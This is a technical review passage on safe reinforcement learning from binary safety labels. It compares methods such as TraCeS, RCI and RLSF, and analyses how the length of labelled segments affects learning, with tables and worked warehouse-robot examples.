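The same state now has three different costs. Nearly all the blame falls on the third edge step, which crosses the limit, although the two before it each used up as much of the allowance. This way of assigning fault is only a convention, but it suits a solver because the solver learns to predict future costs and can learn that an edge step has a low cost at first and a high cost after two others.

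The estimator's encoder, again a recurrent network, updates the summary at each step. Its decoder compares the summaries before and after the step and outputs the mean and spread of a log-normal distribution. The estimator draws a number from this distribution and uses its negative as $\log\rho_t$. Log-normal samples are always positive, so the log-credit is never positive. For numerical stability, Low and colleagues also keep the log-credit from falling below −7, so one step can multiply the estimate by no less than about 0.0009. When they loosened this clamp to −10 on four tasks, the average true cost stayed within its limit on all four, and the reward rose on two and fell on two.

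Training minimises binary cross-entropy between $N_t$ and the label at each labelled prefix. This is the exact likelihood with $\rho_t$ in place of the per-state $p_t$, so the gradient from an unsafe label with respect to each log-credit again has magnitude $P/(1-P)$, where $P$ is the estimate for that prefix. The clamp limits each step but not the sum, so this gradient can still vanish over a long stretch. Frequent prefix labels probably help more than the clamp. In the main experiments, with a limit of 25 and a label every 20 steps, the earliest possible unsafe label comes at step 40. If every credit is 0.9, the gradient there is about 0.015, compared with $10^{-23}$ for a single label after 500 steps. Safe labels earlier in the same trajectory also keep the early credits close to 1, which shifts the blame towards the interval where the label changed.

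Low and colleagues give the summary to the policy and to the network that predicts future costs, since the cost of a step depends on it. The evaluator sees only some trajectories, and TraCeS selects those whose estimated total cost has the largest random spread relative to its average. With 1,000 labelled trajectories per run, this rule kept the average true cost below 25 on all twelve tasks, while random selection exceeded 25 on two, Hopper (31.1) and BallRun (30.8).

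### From credits to a constraint

The aim is a policy whose trajectories are acceptable with probability at least $d$. If the estimator is accurate on the policy's own trajectories, the average of $N_T$ over those trajectories approximates this probability, and the constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[N_T\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\prod_t\rho_t\Big]\ge d$$

Solvers such as PPO-Lagrangian need a sum of step costs, and this is an average of products. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, but only if the logarithm moves inside the average. Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the error. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

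$$\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[N_T\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\log\rho_t\Big]$$

If the right-hand side is at least $\log d$, the left-hand side is too. Low and colleagues define the surrogate cost $\tilde c_t=-\log\rho_t$ and the surrogate budget $\tilde b=-\log d$, and require

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\tilde c_t\Big]\le\tilde b$$

This has the form of an ordinary CMDP constraint. It doesn't contain the true costs or the true threshold, and a designer can choose $d$, a share between 0 and 1, without knowing the scale of either.

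The surrogate constraint is stricter than the original, sometimes by a wide margin. For $d=0.9$ the budget is $-\log 0.9=0.105$. Suppose nine of ten trajectories have a score $N_T$ of 1 and the tenth has a score of 0.001, which is roughly what one step at the clamp produces. The average score is 0.9001, so the original constraint holds. But the tenth trajectory has a surrogate cost of 6.9, so the average surrogate cost is 0.69, more than six times the budget. If every rejected trajectory scores 0.001, the surrogate constraint allows only about 1 in 66 to be rejected, so when a designer asks for 90 percent acceptable trajectories, the solver has to produce about 98.5 percent.

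Low and colleagues bound the gap between the two sides of the inequality by the variance of the scores divided by $2\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the lowest possible score. In the example the gap is 0.59 and the bound is about 45,000. They acknowledge that this worst-case bound can be very loose on long trajectories. They argue that the gap shrinks as training makes the scores more alike, and that its effect is always in the cautious direction.

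This caution is limited in tasks that continue indefinitely, because Low and colleagues discount later costs there, and a discounted sum can meet the budget when the full sum exceeds it. With their discount factor of 0.99 per step, a cost of 6.9 at step 300 counts as 0.34.

They also varied $d$ on four tasks. The table lists the average true cost of the resulting policies alongside the share of rejected trajectories that the surrogate constraint allows when each rejected trajectory scores 0.001 and all others score 1.

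| $d$ | Budget $-\log d$ | Rejected share allowed | Ant cost | Hopper cost | AntRun cost | CarRun cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.15% | 20.4 | 18.0 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1.5% | 16.3 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 21.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 3.2% | 20.5 | 26.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 10% | 27.3 | 49.1 | 30.5 | 41.0 |

The choice made little difference between 0.99 and 0.8, and the policies stayed within the true limit of 25 except on Hopper at 0.8. At 0.5, all four policies exceeded it.

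In the earlier work, Low and Kumar found evidence that the Jensen step helps in practice. They compared it with a version that adjusted the penalty weight using the original constraint, which keeps the average outside the logarithm. That version missed the 90 percent target on all seven tasks in the main results, and they conclude that it set the weight too low.

### Results on twelve tasks

Four of the twelve tasks have a robot running under a speed limit, four are Circle tasks with boundaries, and four are Run tasks, in which a robot must run down an avenue between two boundaries. Episodes last from 100 to 1,000 steps. A script with access to the true costs labelled a prefix every 20 steps, or every 5 in the Run tasks, and marked it safe if its total cost was below 25. TraCeS received neither the costs nor the limit. Low and colleagues ran each experiment with eight random seeds and, after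 training, measured the average true cost over 100 new trajectories. The table gives the reward as a share of what PPO-Lagrangian earned with the true costs.

| Task | TraCeS cost | Learned-threshold baseline cost | TraCeS reward share | Baseline reward share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 16.2 | 25.3 | 93% | 86% |
| Point Circle 2 | 19.8 | 22.7 | 99% | 96% |
| Car Circle 1 | 11.3 | 28.2 | 95% | 98% |
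| Car Circle 2 | 11.9 | 44.0 | 94% | 94% |
| Ant | 19.5 | 20.3 | 87% | 93% |
| HalfCheetah | 22.4 | 99.7 | 79% | 87% |
| Hopper | 17.1 | 284.2 | 154% | 155% |
| Walker2d | 24.1 | 16.7 | 82% | 93% |
| AntRun | 21.4 | 33.3 | 86% | 96% |
| BallRun | 24.7 | 35.3 | 79% | 84% |
| CarRun | 23.3 | 13.3 | 98% | 99% |
| DroneRun | 13.6 | 18.1 | 96% | 97% |

TraCeS stayed below the limit of 25 on all twelve tasks, while the baseline that learns a threshold exceeded it on seven. With only 1,000 labelled trajectories per run, TraCeS still met the limit on every task and the baseline failed on ten, but TraCeS's reward fell, by a quarter on Walker2d. These results are averages over seeds, and some individual runs probably exceeded the limit on BallRun, where the average was 24.7 and the standard deviation 0.8.

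PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs exceeded the limit of 25 on five tasks, and CPPO-PID, a variant that adjusts its penalty weight more smoothly, exceeded it on one. PPO-Lagrangian aims for an average cost of 25 and oscillates around it, while TraCeS aims to keep nearly every trajectory under 25, which tends to leave the average lower. These results therefore don't show that TraCeS solves the problem better than a method given the true costs. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a limit on the expected cost does not guarantee that any particular trajectory stays within it. If half the trajectories cost 20 and half cost 29, the average of 24.5 is within the limit, but an evaluator who applies the limit to each trajectory would reject half of them. A policy can also exceed the limit on average while most of its trajectories stay within it, as with the one 500-step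 excursion among ten trajectories. The benchmark reports the average cost, so it doesn't show whether TraCeS met its target of 90 percent acceptance.

Low and colleagues also ran RLSF on the eight tasks that its code supports. RLSF had the true threshold, which TraCeS lacked, and drew its trajectories from a separate copy of the simulator. But Chirra and colleagues did not design RLSF for accumulated-cost labels, and the tolerance of 25 was applied twice, in the labels and in the solver's limit. The retest therefore does not show which method is better on the kind of labels RLSF was designed for.

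Even so, the comparison is close. TraCeS earned more reward on six of the eight tasks, and RLSF exceeded the cost limit only on Car Circle 1. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, RLSF earned more reward than TraCeS and had far lower costs, at 0.5 against 22.4 on HalfCheetah and 0.3 against 24.1 on Walker2d. TraCeS used fewer labelled trajectories on six of the eight tasks, including HalfCheetah, where it used 2,749 and RLSF used 4,349. Low and colleagues then repeated three tasks with the number of trajectories for TraCeS set slightly below RLSF's average. RLSF matched or exceeded TraCeS's reward on all three, again with much lower costs.

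Counting labelled trajectories understates the work of labelling. At one label per 20 steps, a HalfCheetah trajectory has 50 labels, and 2,749 trajectories have about 137,000. A script produces these without human effort. A person could mark only the checkpoint where the trajectory became unacceptable, because violations are assumed to be permanent and this determines all later labels. TraCeS can also learn from fewer checkpoints or from one label at the end, usually with weaker results.

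Wrong labels hurt the method more on some tasks than on others. With 1,000 labelled trajectories and 5 percent of labels flipped at random, three of four tasks stayed within the limit, but Hopper's cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9. With 20 percent flipped, Hopper's cost reached 49.0 and the reward on AntRun fell from 494 to 310. Low and colleagues expect noise to make the method more cautious, because noisy labels spread out the scores and widen the Jensen gap. AntRun and CarRun mostly fit that explanation up to 10 percent noise, since reward and cost both fell, but Hopper's rising cost contradicts it.

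In the main experiments, the estimator trained on labelled trajectories before the policy started to learn, and it classified 89 to 97 percent of held-out trajectories correctly. Its starting accuracy was substantially lower in the runs with flipped labels. Four further runs started from a random estimator and still kept the cost below 25, but with less reward (1,935 instead of 2,373 on HalfCheetah).

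### A small test with a human evaluator

In one experiment, Low and colleagues trained HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, to stay upright for 150 steps using a person's labels. They switched off the usual reward so that only the labels guided learning. The annotator watched trajectories and marked those with a fall. Each method trained on 100 labelled trajectories for each of three seeds. The annotator then judged 10 new trajectories per seed without knowing which method had produced them.

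| Method | Trajectories without a fall | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | 66.7% | 17.0 |
| RLSF | 50.0% | 8.2 |
| learned-threshold baseline | 33.3% | 26.2 |

In whole numbers, that is 20, 15 and 10 out of 30. If TraCeS and RLSF were equally good and all 30 trajectories were independent, a gap of five or more would arise by chance about three times in ten. Trajectories from the same seed share a policy, so the evidence is even weaker. TraCeS also falls well short of the 90 percent acceptance it targets in the main experiments.

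The task tested little of what sets TraCeS apart. A single fall makes a trajectory unacceptable, so the label follows the any-unsafe-state rule, and the annotator never had to judge whether some behaviour had gone on for too long. The experiment shows that TraCeS can learn something useful from 100 human judgements, but testing its main idea would require people to label trajectories for something like time spent off the lane.

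Low and colleagues describe the credits as surrogates that are useful for control, and say that TraCeS does not aim to recover a unique set of true costs. The labels cannot determine such a set. If only the end of the five-step warehouse trajectory has a label, moving two units of cost from the last edge step to the aisle leaves $N_5$ at 0.01 and the loss unchanged. Labels on earlier prefixes narrow the choice, as do other trajectories in which the aisle leads to a safe label, but between two neighbouring checkpoints the division of blame depends on which division is easiest for the network to learn.

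### Spreading a stop signal over earlier steps

TraCeS estimates whether a violation has already happened. A second approach, which comes from work on delayed rewards, predicts whether one will happen and sets each step's cost to the change in that prediction. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) describes two ways to turn a reward given at the end of an episode into a reward for each step. Return decomposition trains a model to predict the episode's total reward from its states and derives the step rewards from the model. Uniform redistribution assumes all states contribute equally and gives each state the average total reward of the episodes in which it occurs. If the labels are 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, that average is the fraction of the state's trajectories that are unsafe, which is essentially what the copied-label loss computes.

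*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, from August 2026, applies return decomposition to costs. Its method, RCI, works offline from a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot request more labels. A safety monitor stops each unsafe episode at the first violation, and that episode gets a total cost of 1. Episodes that are not stopped get 0. The stop marks the violation but not the earlier steps that led to it.

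A recurrent network learns to predict the episode's total cost $C$ from its states. Let $\hat C_t$ be its prediction after step $t$, with $\hat C_0=0$. The cost of a step is the change in the prediction, and the last step also absorbs whatever error remains:

$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1}\quad(t<T)\qquad\qquad \tilde c_T=\hat C_T-\hat C_{T-1}+\big(C-\hat C_T\big)$$

In the original warehouse data, suppose the robot visits its states in the order listed and a monitor stops it at the edge. All 100 episodes start in the aisle and 30 end at the edge, so the best prediction after the aisle is 0.3. After the dock it is 0, and after the ramp it is 0.6, because 30 of the 50 episodes that climb the ramp continue to the edge.

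| Episode | Cost of the aisle | Cost of the next state | Cost of the edge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aisle, dock | 0.30 | −0.30 | | 0 |
| aisle, ramp | 0.30 | −0.30 | | 0 |
| aisle, ramp, edge | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 |

Each row adds up to the episode's label. The researchers prove that this holds for any prediction model, however inaccurate, because the last step's cost makes up the difference. If the step costs of every trajectory add up to its label, every policy has the same expected total cost as before. This leaves unchanged which policies satisfy the constraint, which of them is best, and the combined objective that a Lagrangian solver optimises at any penalty weight. The researchers expect learning to improve because a network that predicts future costs gets a signal at every step instead of only at the rare stops.

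The theorem does not show that the blame fell on the right steps, because any division of the cost that adds up correctly satisfies it, including one that puts the whole cost on the first step. It also allows a step's cost to depend on the trajectory. For example, the ramp costs −0.30 in one row and 0.30 in another. A solver whose networks take only the current state as input has to average the two. The ramp's average is 0.06, which gives the three routes totals of 0, 0.36 and 0.76 instead of 0, 0 and 1. With a budget of 0, the robot would avoid the harmless ramp route, as it did under the copied-label loss. A budget between 0.36 and 0.76 would allow the ramp and still exclude the edge, so the method depends on tuning the budget.

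The researchers tested RCI on a simulated highway, where coming too close to another vehicle is unsafe, and on a robot arm that must reach a target without entering a spherical hazard. Each task had 5,000 recorded episodes from policies optimized for reward without regard for safety. On the highway, the main data set also included random driving. For every method, they tried budgets from the 10th to the 50th percentile of the recorded costs, trained three policies for each budget, and evaluated the one with the fewest violations over 1,000 new episodes.

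The researchers report that RCI cut violation rates roughly fivefold across the two tasks, but they don't name the baseline for that figure. RCI had fewer violations than a solver using the raw stop signal and one using a classifier trained to recognise states from unsafe episodes. On the highway, its return did not differ significantly from that of a policy trained on reward alone ($p=0.35$), but with five seeds per method, such a test could easily miss a moderate loss. RCI also kept its advantage when the recorded driving was purely reward-seeking or purely random. Violations rose less for RCI than for the other two solvers when the researchers moved the stop signal by up to 15 steps and, in a separate test, when they flipped the labels of 20 percent of the episodes.

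The learned costs on the highway rise gradually as the car approaches traffic, while the raw stop signal produces a high cost only at the moment of violation. The researchers take this as evidence that the method recovers which events caused the violation, but they also list as a limitation that it captures statistical associations and not causal ones. The warehouse example supports the limitation. The aisle is harmless, but it costs 0.30 on every visit because 30 percent of the recorded episodes that begin there end badly. This changes no decision as long as every route starts in the aisle. If the warehouse opens a second door that leads straight to the ramp, the aisle's cost becomes a reason to use that door, and the recorded data contain no episode that would correct that cost.

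## Choosing the length of a labelled segment

The methods described so far take the segment length as given, but the designer has to choose it before the evaluator labels anything. Longer segments require fewer judgments, but when one is labelled unsafe, many states in it could be to blame. Labelling a single step shows whether that step is unsafe, but most such labels are "safe", as expected, and so provide little information. The best length depends mainly on how often the agent does something unsafe.

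### The information in one label

Suppose each step is unsafe with probability $q$, independently of the others. Under the any-unsafe-state rule, a segment of $k$ steps gets an unsafe label with probability

$$u=1-(1-q)^k$$

Information theory measures an answer in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds is worth 1 bit, and an answer that was certain in advance is worth 0. A correct label is worth

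$$h(u)=-u\log_2 u-(1-u)\log_2(1-u)$$

bits. The table gives the values for $q=0.01$ and an episode of 1,000 steps. The last column is the share of a safe state's visits that fall in segments labelled unsafe.

| Segment length | Judgments per episode | Segments labelled unsafe | Bits per label | Bits per episode | Safe visits blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 81 | 0% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6% | 0.45 | 45 | 8.6% |
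| 20 | 50 | 18% | 0.68 | 34 | 17% |
| 69 | 14.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 14.5 | 49.5% |
| 500 | 2 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 0.1 | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.996% | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 99.996% |

If each state independently has a 1 percent chance of being unsafe, a label gives the most information on a segment of 69 steps, because half of such segments contain an unsafe state. Nearly every 500-step segment contains one, so its label gives little information. An unsafe label raises the probability that a given state in the segment is unsafe from 1 percent to 10.5 percent for 10 steps, 2 percent for 69 steps, and 1.007 percent for 500 steps.

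Single-step labels give the most information per episode, 81 bits, but require 1,000 judgments. Segments of 20 steps give 34 bits from 50 judgments. The evaluator also has to watch the steps, so the best length depends on how long a judgment takes compared with watching a step. If one judgment takes as long as watching 10 steps, segments of 14 steps give the most information per hour. If it takes as long as watching 100 steps, the best length is 41 steps.

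Segments of 69 steps are the most informative, but at 70 steps the copied-label loss gives every safe state a cost. The two lengths are close because both mark the point where about half the segments are unsafe. A method that copies labels therefore needs segments shorter than the most informative length, with some margin because each state is visited only a limited number of times. For a safe state with 10 visits in separate segments, the chance of a wrongly assigned cost is 0.3 percent at 20 steps, 15 percent at 50 and 36 percent at 69.

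These figures assume that unsafe steps are scattered. If they come in runs of 50, a label on a 500-step trajectory provides up to 0.47 bits of information instead of 0.06, and long segments work much better than the table shows.

### Regret and the flat part of the sigmoid

Reinforcement-learning theorists have studied the same choice for rewards. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide each episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments. Every step has a hidden reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, and the evaluator gives each segment a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If the segment's total reward is $x$, the probability of a thumbs up is the sigmoid

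$$\mu(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

They measure learning by regret, the total reward that the agent loses over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. Their algorithm has a regret bound that contains the factor

$$\exp\Big(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\Big)$$

They also prove a lower bound that no algorithm can beat on the hardest problems once there are enough episodes. The bound contains the same exponential, up to an arbitrarily small constant in the exponent, multiplied by $\sqrt{m}$.

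The exponential comes from the shape of the sigmoid, which is steep near 0 and almost flat far from it. Suppose $H\,r_{\max}=10$ and the evaluator labels whole episodes. An excellent episode has a total of 10 and gets a thumbs down 4.5 times in 100,000, while one that is 10 percent worse has a total of 9 and gets one 12.3 times in 100,000. Telling them apart would take tens of thousands of labels. With ten segments per episode, the segment totals are 1 and 0.9, and the probabilities of a thumbs up are 73.1 and 71.1 percent. The ten labels from one episode provide about 220 times as much evidence about which policy is better as the single label.

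| Segments $m$ | Largest segment total | Slope of the sigmoid there | $e^{10/2m}$ | $e^{10/2m}\sqrt m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.000045 | 148 | 148 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.0066 | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.105 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.197 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.249 | 1.05 | 10.5 |

Du and colleagues focus on the exponential because it usually dominates. But in the last column, the gain from more segments stops at $m=H\,r_{\max}$, which is 10 here. With 100 segments, the totals in the example shrink to 0.1 and 0.09, and the probabilities of a thumbs up are 52.5 and 52.2 percent. Each label is then nearly a coin toss, and all 100 together provide less evidence than the 10 did.

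The any-unsafe-state rule has no such penalty for short segments, because a correct label on a single step shows whether that step is safe. Unlike this rule, the sigmoid lets good steps make up for bad ones and allows the same segment to get different labels on different occasions. The sigmoid is also flat at both ends, so a long segment of good behaviour is as uninformative as a long segment of bad behaviour, whereas under the any-unsafe-state rule a safe label on 500 steps means that all 500 are safe.

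The exponential formula therefore does not apply directly to safety labels, but the number of visits a safe state needs to get one safe label also grows exponentially with segment length $k$. The average is $(1-q)^{-(k-1)}$ visits. At $q=0.01$, that is 1.1 visits for 10-step segments and about 23,000 for 1,000-step segments.

### Scores instead of verdicts

Du and colleagues also study an evaluator who reports each segment's total reward, with some noise from every step. In that case the best achievable regret depends on $m$ only logarithmically. If each step adds noise with variance 1, the reported total for a 100-step episode has variance 100, and so does the sum of ten segment totals with variance 10 each. Splitting the episode therefore doesn't give a more precise estimate of its total, and a policy's value depends only on that total.

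Du and colleagues tested both results with $H=100$, $r_{\max}=0.5$ and nine values of $m$ from 1 to 100, averaging over 20 runs. With binary labels, 9 states, 5 actions and 30,000 episodes, regret fell rapidly as $m$ rose, especially between $m=1$ and $m=20$. With totals, on a smaller problem of 3 states and 1,000 episodes, regret barely changed for small $m$ and fell slightly for large $m$.

The binary experiment supports the direction of the effect the theory predicts but cannot confirm its size. The exponential factor rises from 3.5 to about 72 billion as $m$ falls from 20 to 1, but regret over 30,000 episodes cannot exceed 3 million, because each episode adds at most 100. With 9 states and 5 actions, the lower bound for $m=1$ applies only after more than $10^{21}$ episodes.

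For safety, the counterpart of a total would be a count of the unsafe steps in each segment. A count makes long segments more useful, but people have to count correctly, and Chirra and colleagues chose binary labels because people give them more consistently. The result also concerns lost reward, and it does not show that a learner can locate a particular unsafe step as well from one count over a long segment as from separate counts over several short ones.

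### Segments of unequal length

A designer might also cut the episode where something interesting happens. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this for binary labels. It first extends the results of Du and colleagues from a table of states to linear function approximation, where each state's reward is a weighted sum of its known features. This covers continuous state spaces. The exponential factor remains for binary labels, and the number of segments still barely matters for totals.

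In their variable model, the algorithm watches the finished episode, decides how many segments to make and where to cut, and then receives one label per segment. Their regret bound is smallest for equal segments. The bound grows with the square root of a sum over the segments, in which a segment of length $\ell$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{\mu'(\ell\,r_{\max})}=e^{\ell r_{\max}}+e^{-\ell r_{\max}}+2$$

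This grows increasingly fast with length, so lengthening one segment adds more to the sum than shortening another by the same amount removes. With $r_{\max}=1$ and an episode of 10 steps, two segments of 5 steps give a sum of 301, while segments of 2 and 8 steps give 2,992. The bound uses the square root of the sum, so it is about three times as large for the unequal segments. Another term in the bound, which depends on the squared lengths, is also smallest for equal segments.

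This compares upper bounds under the usual method of analysis, so it does not prove that a clever cut never helps. The bound treats every step as if its reward could reach $r_{\max}$, so it does not improve when a cut separates a harmless stretch from a dangerous one. In the warehouse, the most useful place to cut an unsafe segment is between the ramp and the edge, whatever the lengths of the two pieces. The algorithm also must choose all its cuts before it sees any label from that episode, so the result does not cover an evaluator who gets an unsafe label and then looks more closely.

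### Lengths in the RLSF experiments

In their main experiments, Chirra and colleagues labelled either whole episodes (in the position and speed tasks) or single steps (in the obstacle and driving tasks). They suggest labelling whole trajectories in simple environments and shorter segments where episodes are long and violations are sparse.

They also varied the segment length in Point Goal, an obstacle task, and Point Circle, a boundary task. The overestimation bias was considerably higher in Point Goal, where performance dropped significantly. They attribute this to the brief contacts with obstacles.

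The cost threshold is another possible explanation. Point Goal allows an average cost of 40 in 1,000 steps, and RLSF's final policies had an average cost of 35. If the unsafe steps were scattered at random, half of all 20-step segments would contain one, and almost every full episode would be unsafe even though the policy satisfies its constraint. Contacts last for several steps, so the real share of unsafe segments is lower, but whole-episode labels would still produce few safe examples. Point Circle has a threshold of 0, so more episodes are safe as the policy approaches its target, and each safe label shows that all 500 steps of an episode are safe. All seven tasks with whole-episode labels had a threshold of 0, and the four obstacle tasks had thresholds of 35 or 40. The ablation compares two tasks that differ in both the threshold and the length of the violations, so it does not show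 which matters more.

In the driving tasks, if half of an untrained driver's steps are unsafe, only one 10-step segment in 1,024 is safe. Without safe labels, the copied-label loss gives every state the same cost, so the policy doesn't become safer and the next round of labels is no better. When more than about 38 percent of steps are unsafe, a label on a longer segment is no more informative than a label on a single step.

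Single-step labels avoid this problem, but a driving run needed roughly 290,000 to 620,000 of them. An untested alternative is to label single steps only until the policy is no longer unsafe most of the time.

### Checkpoints in the TraCeS experiments

TraCeS, the method that estimates at each step whether a violation has already happened, uses labels on prefixes, so the interval between labelled checkpoints serves as the segment length. Low and colleagues varied this interval on four tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, using 1,000 labelled trajectories per run. Each cell gives the average reward followed by the average true cost, which should be at most 25.

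| Task | Label every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,522; 16.3 | 2,767; 14.3 | 2,803; 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,086; 21.3 | 2,131; 28.3 | 1,991; 22.6 |
| Hopper | 1,426; 18.0 | 1,505; 24.5 | 1,502; 26.3 |
| Walker2d | 1,657; 22.6 | 1,398; 29.6 | 1,380; 28.0 |

With fewer labels, the Walker2d policy lost about a sixth of its reward and exceeded the limit. Low and colleagues suggest that walking well in this task means moving close to the speed limit, so small errors in the credits change the policy. On Ant, fewer labels went with higher reward and lower cost. HalfCheetah exceeded the limit at 40 steps but not at 100, which looks like random variation between runs.

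The effect is small partly because violations are permanent, so a trajectory's checkpoint labels show only where "safe" changes to "unsafe". The labels from 50 checkpoints have 51 possible sequences and carry at most 5.7 bits, while those from 10 checkpoints have 11 and carry at most 3.5 bits. Cutting the labels by 80 percent thus removes less than 40 percent of the maximum information. The estimator's pretraining probably helped too, and the count of 1,000 excludes the trajectories used for it.

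With a single label at the end of each episode, the maximum falls to 1 bit. Low and colleagues tested this with 5,000 labelled trajectories.

| Task | Checkpoints, 1,000 trajectories | End label only, 5,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,522; 16.3 | 2,519; 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,086; 21.3 | 1,530; 50.8 |
| AntRun | 494; 23.0 | 518; 26.6 |
| CarRun | 566; 21.4 | 511; 6.2 |

The end-label runs had five times as many trajectories but only 5,000 labels, compared with 40,000 or 50,000. On Ant, the results were the same with a tenth of the labels. On HalfCheetah, the reward fell by a quarter and the cost was twice the limit, with a standard deviation of 51.6, so some runs failed badly. Which kind of labelling is better for a human evaluator depends on whether judging or watching takes longer, since someone has to watch all 5,000 trajectories.

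### Splitting an unsafe segment

After labelling a segment unsafe, an evaluator can look again at one half of it. Suppose the segment has 64 steps and the first violation is at step 41.

| Question | Steps shown | Answer | First violation must be in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32 | safe | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–48 | unsafe | 33–48 |
| 3 | 33–40 | safe | 41–48 |
| 4 | 41–44 | unsafe | 41–44 |
| 5 | 41–42 | unsafe | 41–42 |
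| 6 | 41 | unsafe | 41 |

Each answer halves the number of steps that could be the first violation, so six questions are enough for 64 steps and ten for 1,000. The safe answers also show that steps 1 to 40 are safe. Steps 42 to 64 remain unknown, because the search finds only the first violation, at step 41.

In the warehouse, one question per segment is enough to identify the unsafe state. The evaluator labels the aisle and ramp of an unsafe aisle-ramp-edge segment safe, so the edge must be unsafe. This works even without the 20 safe aisle-and-ramp segments, when the ramp and the edge always occur together and cannot be told apart from the original labels. The robot doesn't need to make new recordings, because the evaluator judges part of an existing one. With all 100 segments, splitting six of the 30 unsafe ones also corrects the copied-label loss, because six of the ramp's visits change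 from unsafe to safe, leaving 26 safe and 24 unsafe.

Splitting is a form of group testing, which statisticians developed during the Second World War to screen recruits' blood for syphilis. A laboratory mixes samples from several people, tests the mixture, and tests individuals only if the mixture is positive. Similarly, an evaluator can label short segments and then label every step of the unsafe ones. At $q=0.01$, segments of 11 steps need the fewest judgments, about 196 per 1,000 steps.

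Repeated halving does much better. The evaluator judges whether the next 64 steps are safe and, if they are, moves on to the following 64. If they are unsafe, the evaluator finds the first unsafe step with six more judgments, each halving the steps left to search, and starts the next segment right after it. At $q=0.01$, 47 percent of the segments are unsafe, so a round takes $1+6\times0.474=3.85$ judgments on average and labels 47.4 steps. Labelling every step correctly therefore takes 81.1 judgments per 1,000 steps. The labels for 1,000 steps contain 80.8 bits of information, and a yes-or-no judgment provides at most 1 bit, so any scheme that labels every step correctly needs at least 80.8 judgments on average.

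The calculation again assumes that violations are scattered. The scheme would use seven questions on each step in a run of 50 unsafe steps, or 350 in all. The evaluator should instead find the start of the run and then search for its end by asking whether every step in a stretch is unsafe.

Wrong answers are a more serious problem. If the evaluator gets 5 percent of the questions wrong, about 26 percent of the six-question searches contain at least one error, and an error usually sends the search to the wrong place. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer lowers the 26 percent to about 4 percent, but takes 18 questions. A check that takes fewer questions is to show the evaluator the step that the search found, and then everything before it.

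Under the accumulated-cost rule, the evaluator cannot judge the halves separately. If the limit is two steps on the edge and a trajectory has three, a cut can leave one edge step in the first half and two in the second, so both halves are acceptable. The evaluator has to judge prefixes instead. With a checkpoint every 20 steps, the labels leave 20 candidates for the step that crossed the limit, and the evaluator can find it with at most five more prefix judgments. Similarly, six prefix judgments can replace the 50 checkpoint labels on a 1,000-step trajectory, because they are enough to distinguish the 51 possible rows of labels.

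### A procedure for setting the length

The calculations above suggest the following procedure for the any-unsafe-state rule. Neither RLSF nor TraCeS changed the segment length during training, so nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. **Estimate the unsafe rate.** The evaluator labels a small sample of segments from the current policy. If a share $u$ of the segments with length $k$ is unsafe, the rate per step is about $1-(1-u)^{1/k}$. For example, 8 unsafe labels on 40 segments of 20 steps give a rate of 1.1 percent, though a sample this small is consistent with anything from about 0.6 to 2.1 percent. If all the labels are unsafe, the evaluator halves the length and tries again.

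2. **Pick a starting length.** The most informative length is about $0.69/q$, which suits a method that fits the exact likelihood. A method that copies labels needs about a third of that, $0.22/q$, so that only a fifth of a safe state's visits fall in unsafe segments. It is safer to use the high end of the estimate. At 2.1 percent, the two lengths are 32 and 11 steps. The threshold also sets a limit, because a policy that may be unsafe in 40 of 1,000 steps will probably use that allowance. Segments longer than about 17 steps would then be mostly unsafe even at the end of training, unless the violations come in runs.

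3. **Check that a person can judge it.** The evaluator must be able to recognise a violation within the segment. If the rule limits the average speed over the last 50 steps, as in one of Low and Kumar's tasks, nobody can apply it to a clip of 20 steps. Showing the whole trajectory first, as Chirra and colleagues do, gives the evaluator context for short segments.

4. **Watch the share of unsafe labels.** If more than half are unsafe, the segments should be shorter. For copied labels, 40 percent is a better limit. If fewer than 10 percent are unsafe, the segments can be twice as long. With scattered violations, halving the length changes the share from $u$ to $1-\sqrt{1-u}$, so a share of 99 percent falls to 90, then 68, then 44. If the share hardly falls, the unsafe steps come in long runs, and splitting a few segments to find where the runs begin and end will help more than shortening all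 of them.

5. **Split the segments that leave a question open.** The most useful ones contain states with both safe and unsafe labels, such as the ramp, or states that have only ever appeared together. RLSF's buffer stores individual states with copied labels, so it would have to record which segment each state came from. Otherwise the new answers cannot replace the old labels.

6. **Repeat as the policy changes.** An unsafe rate of 5 percent early in training calls for segments of at most 14 steps, and a rate of 0.1 percent later on allows several hundred. The rate can also jump when the policy reaches a new part of the environment, and the segments should then become shorter again.

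## Checking the recovered costs and correcting them

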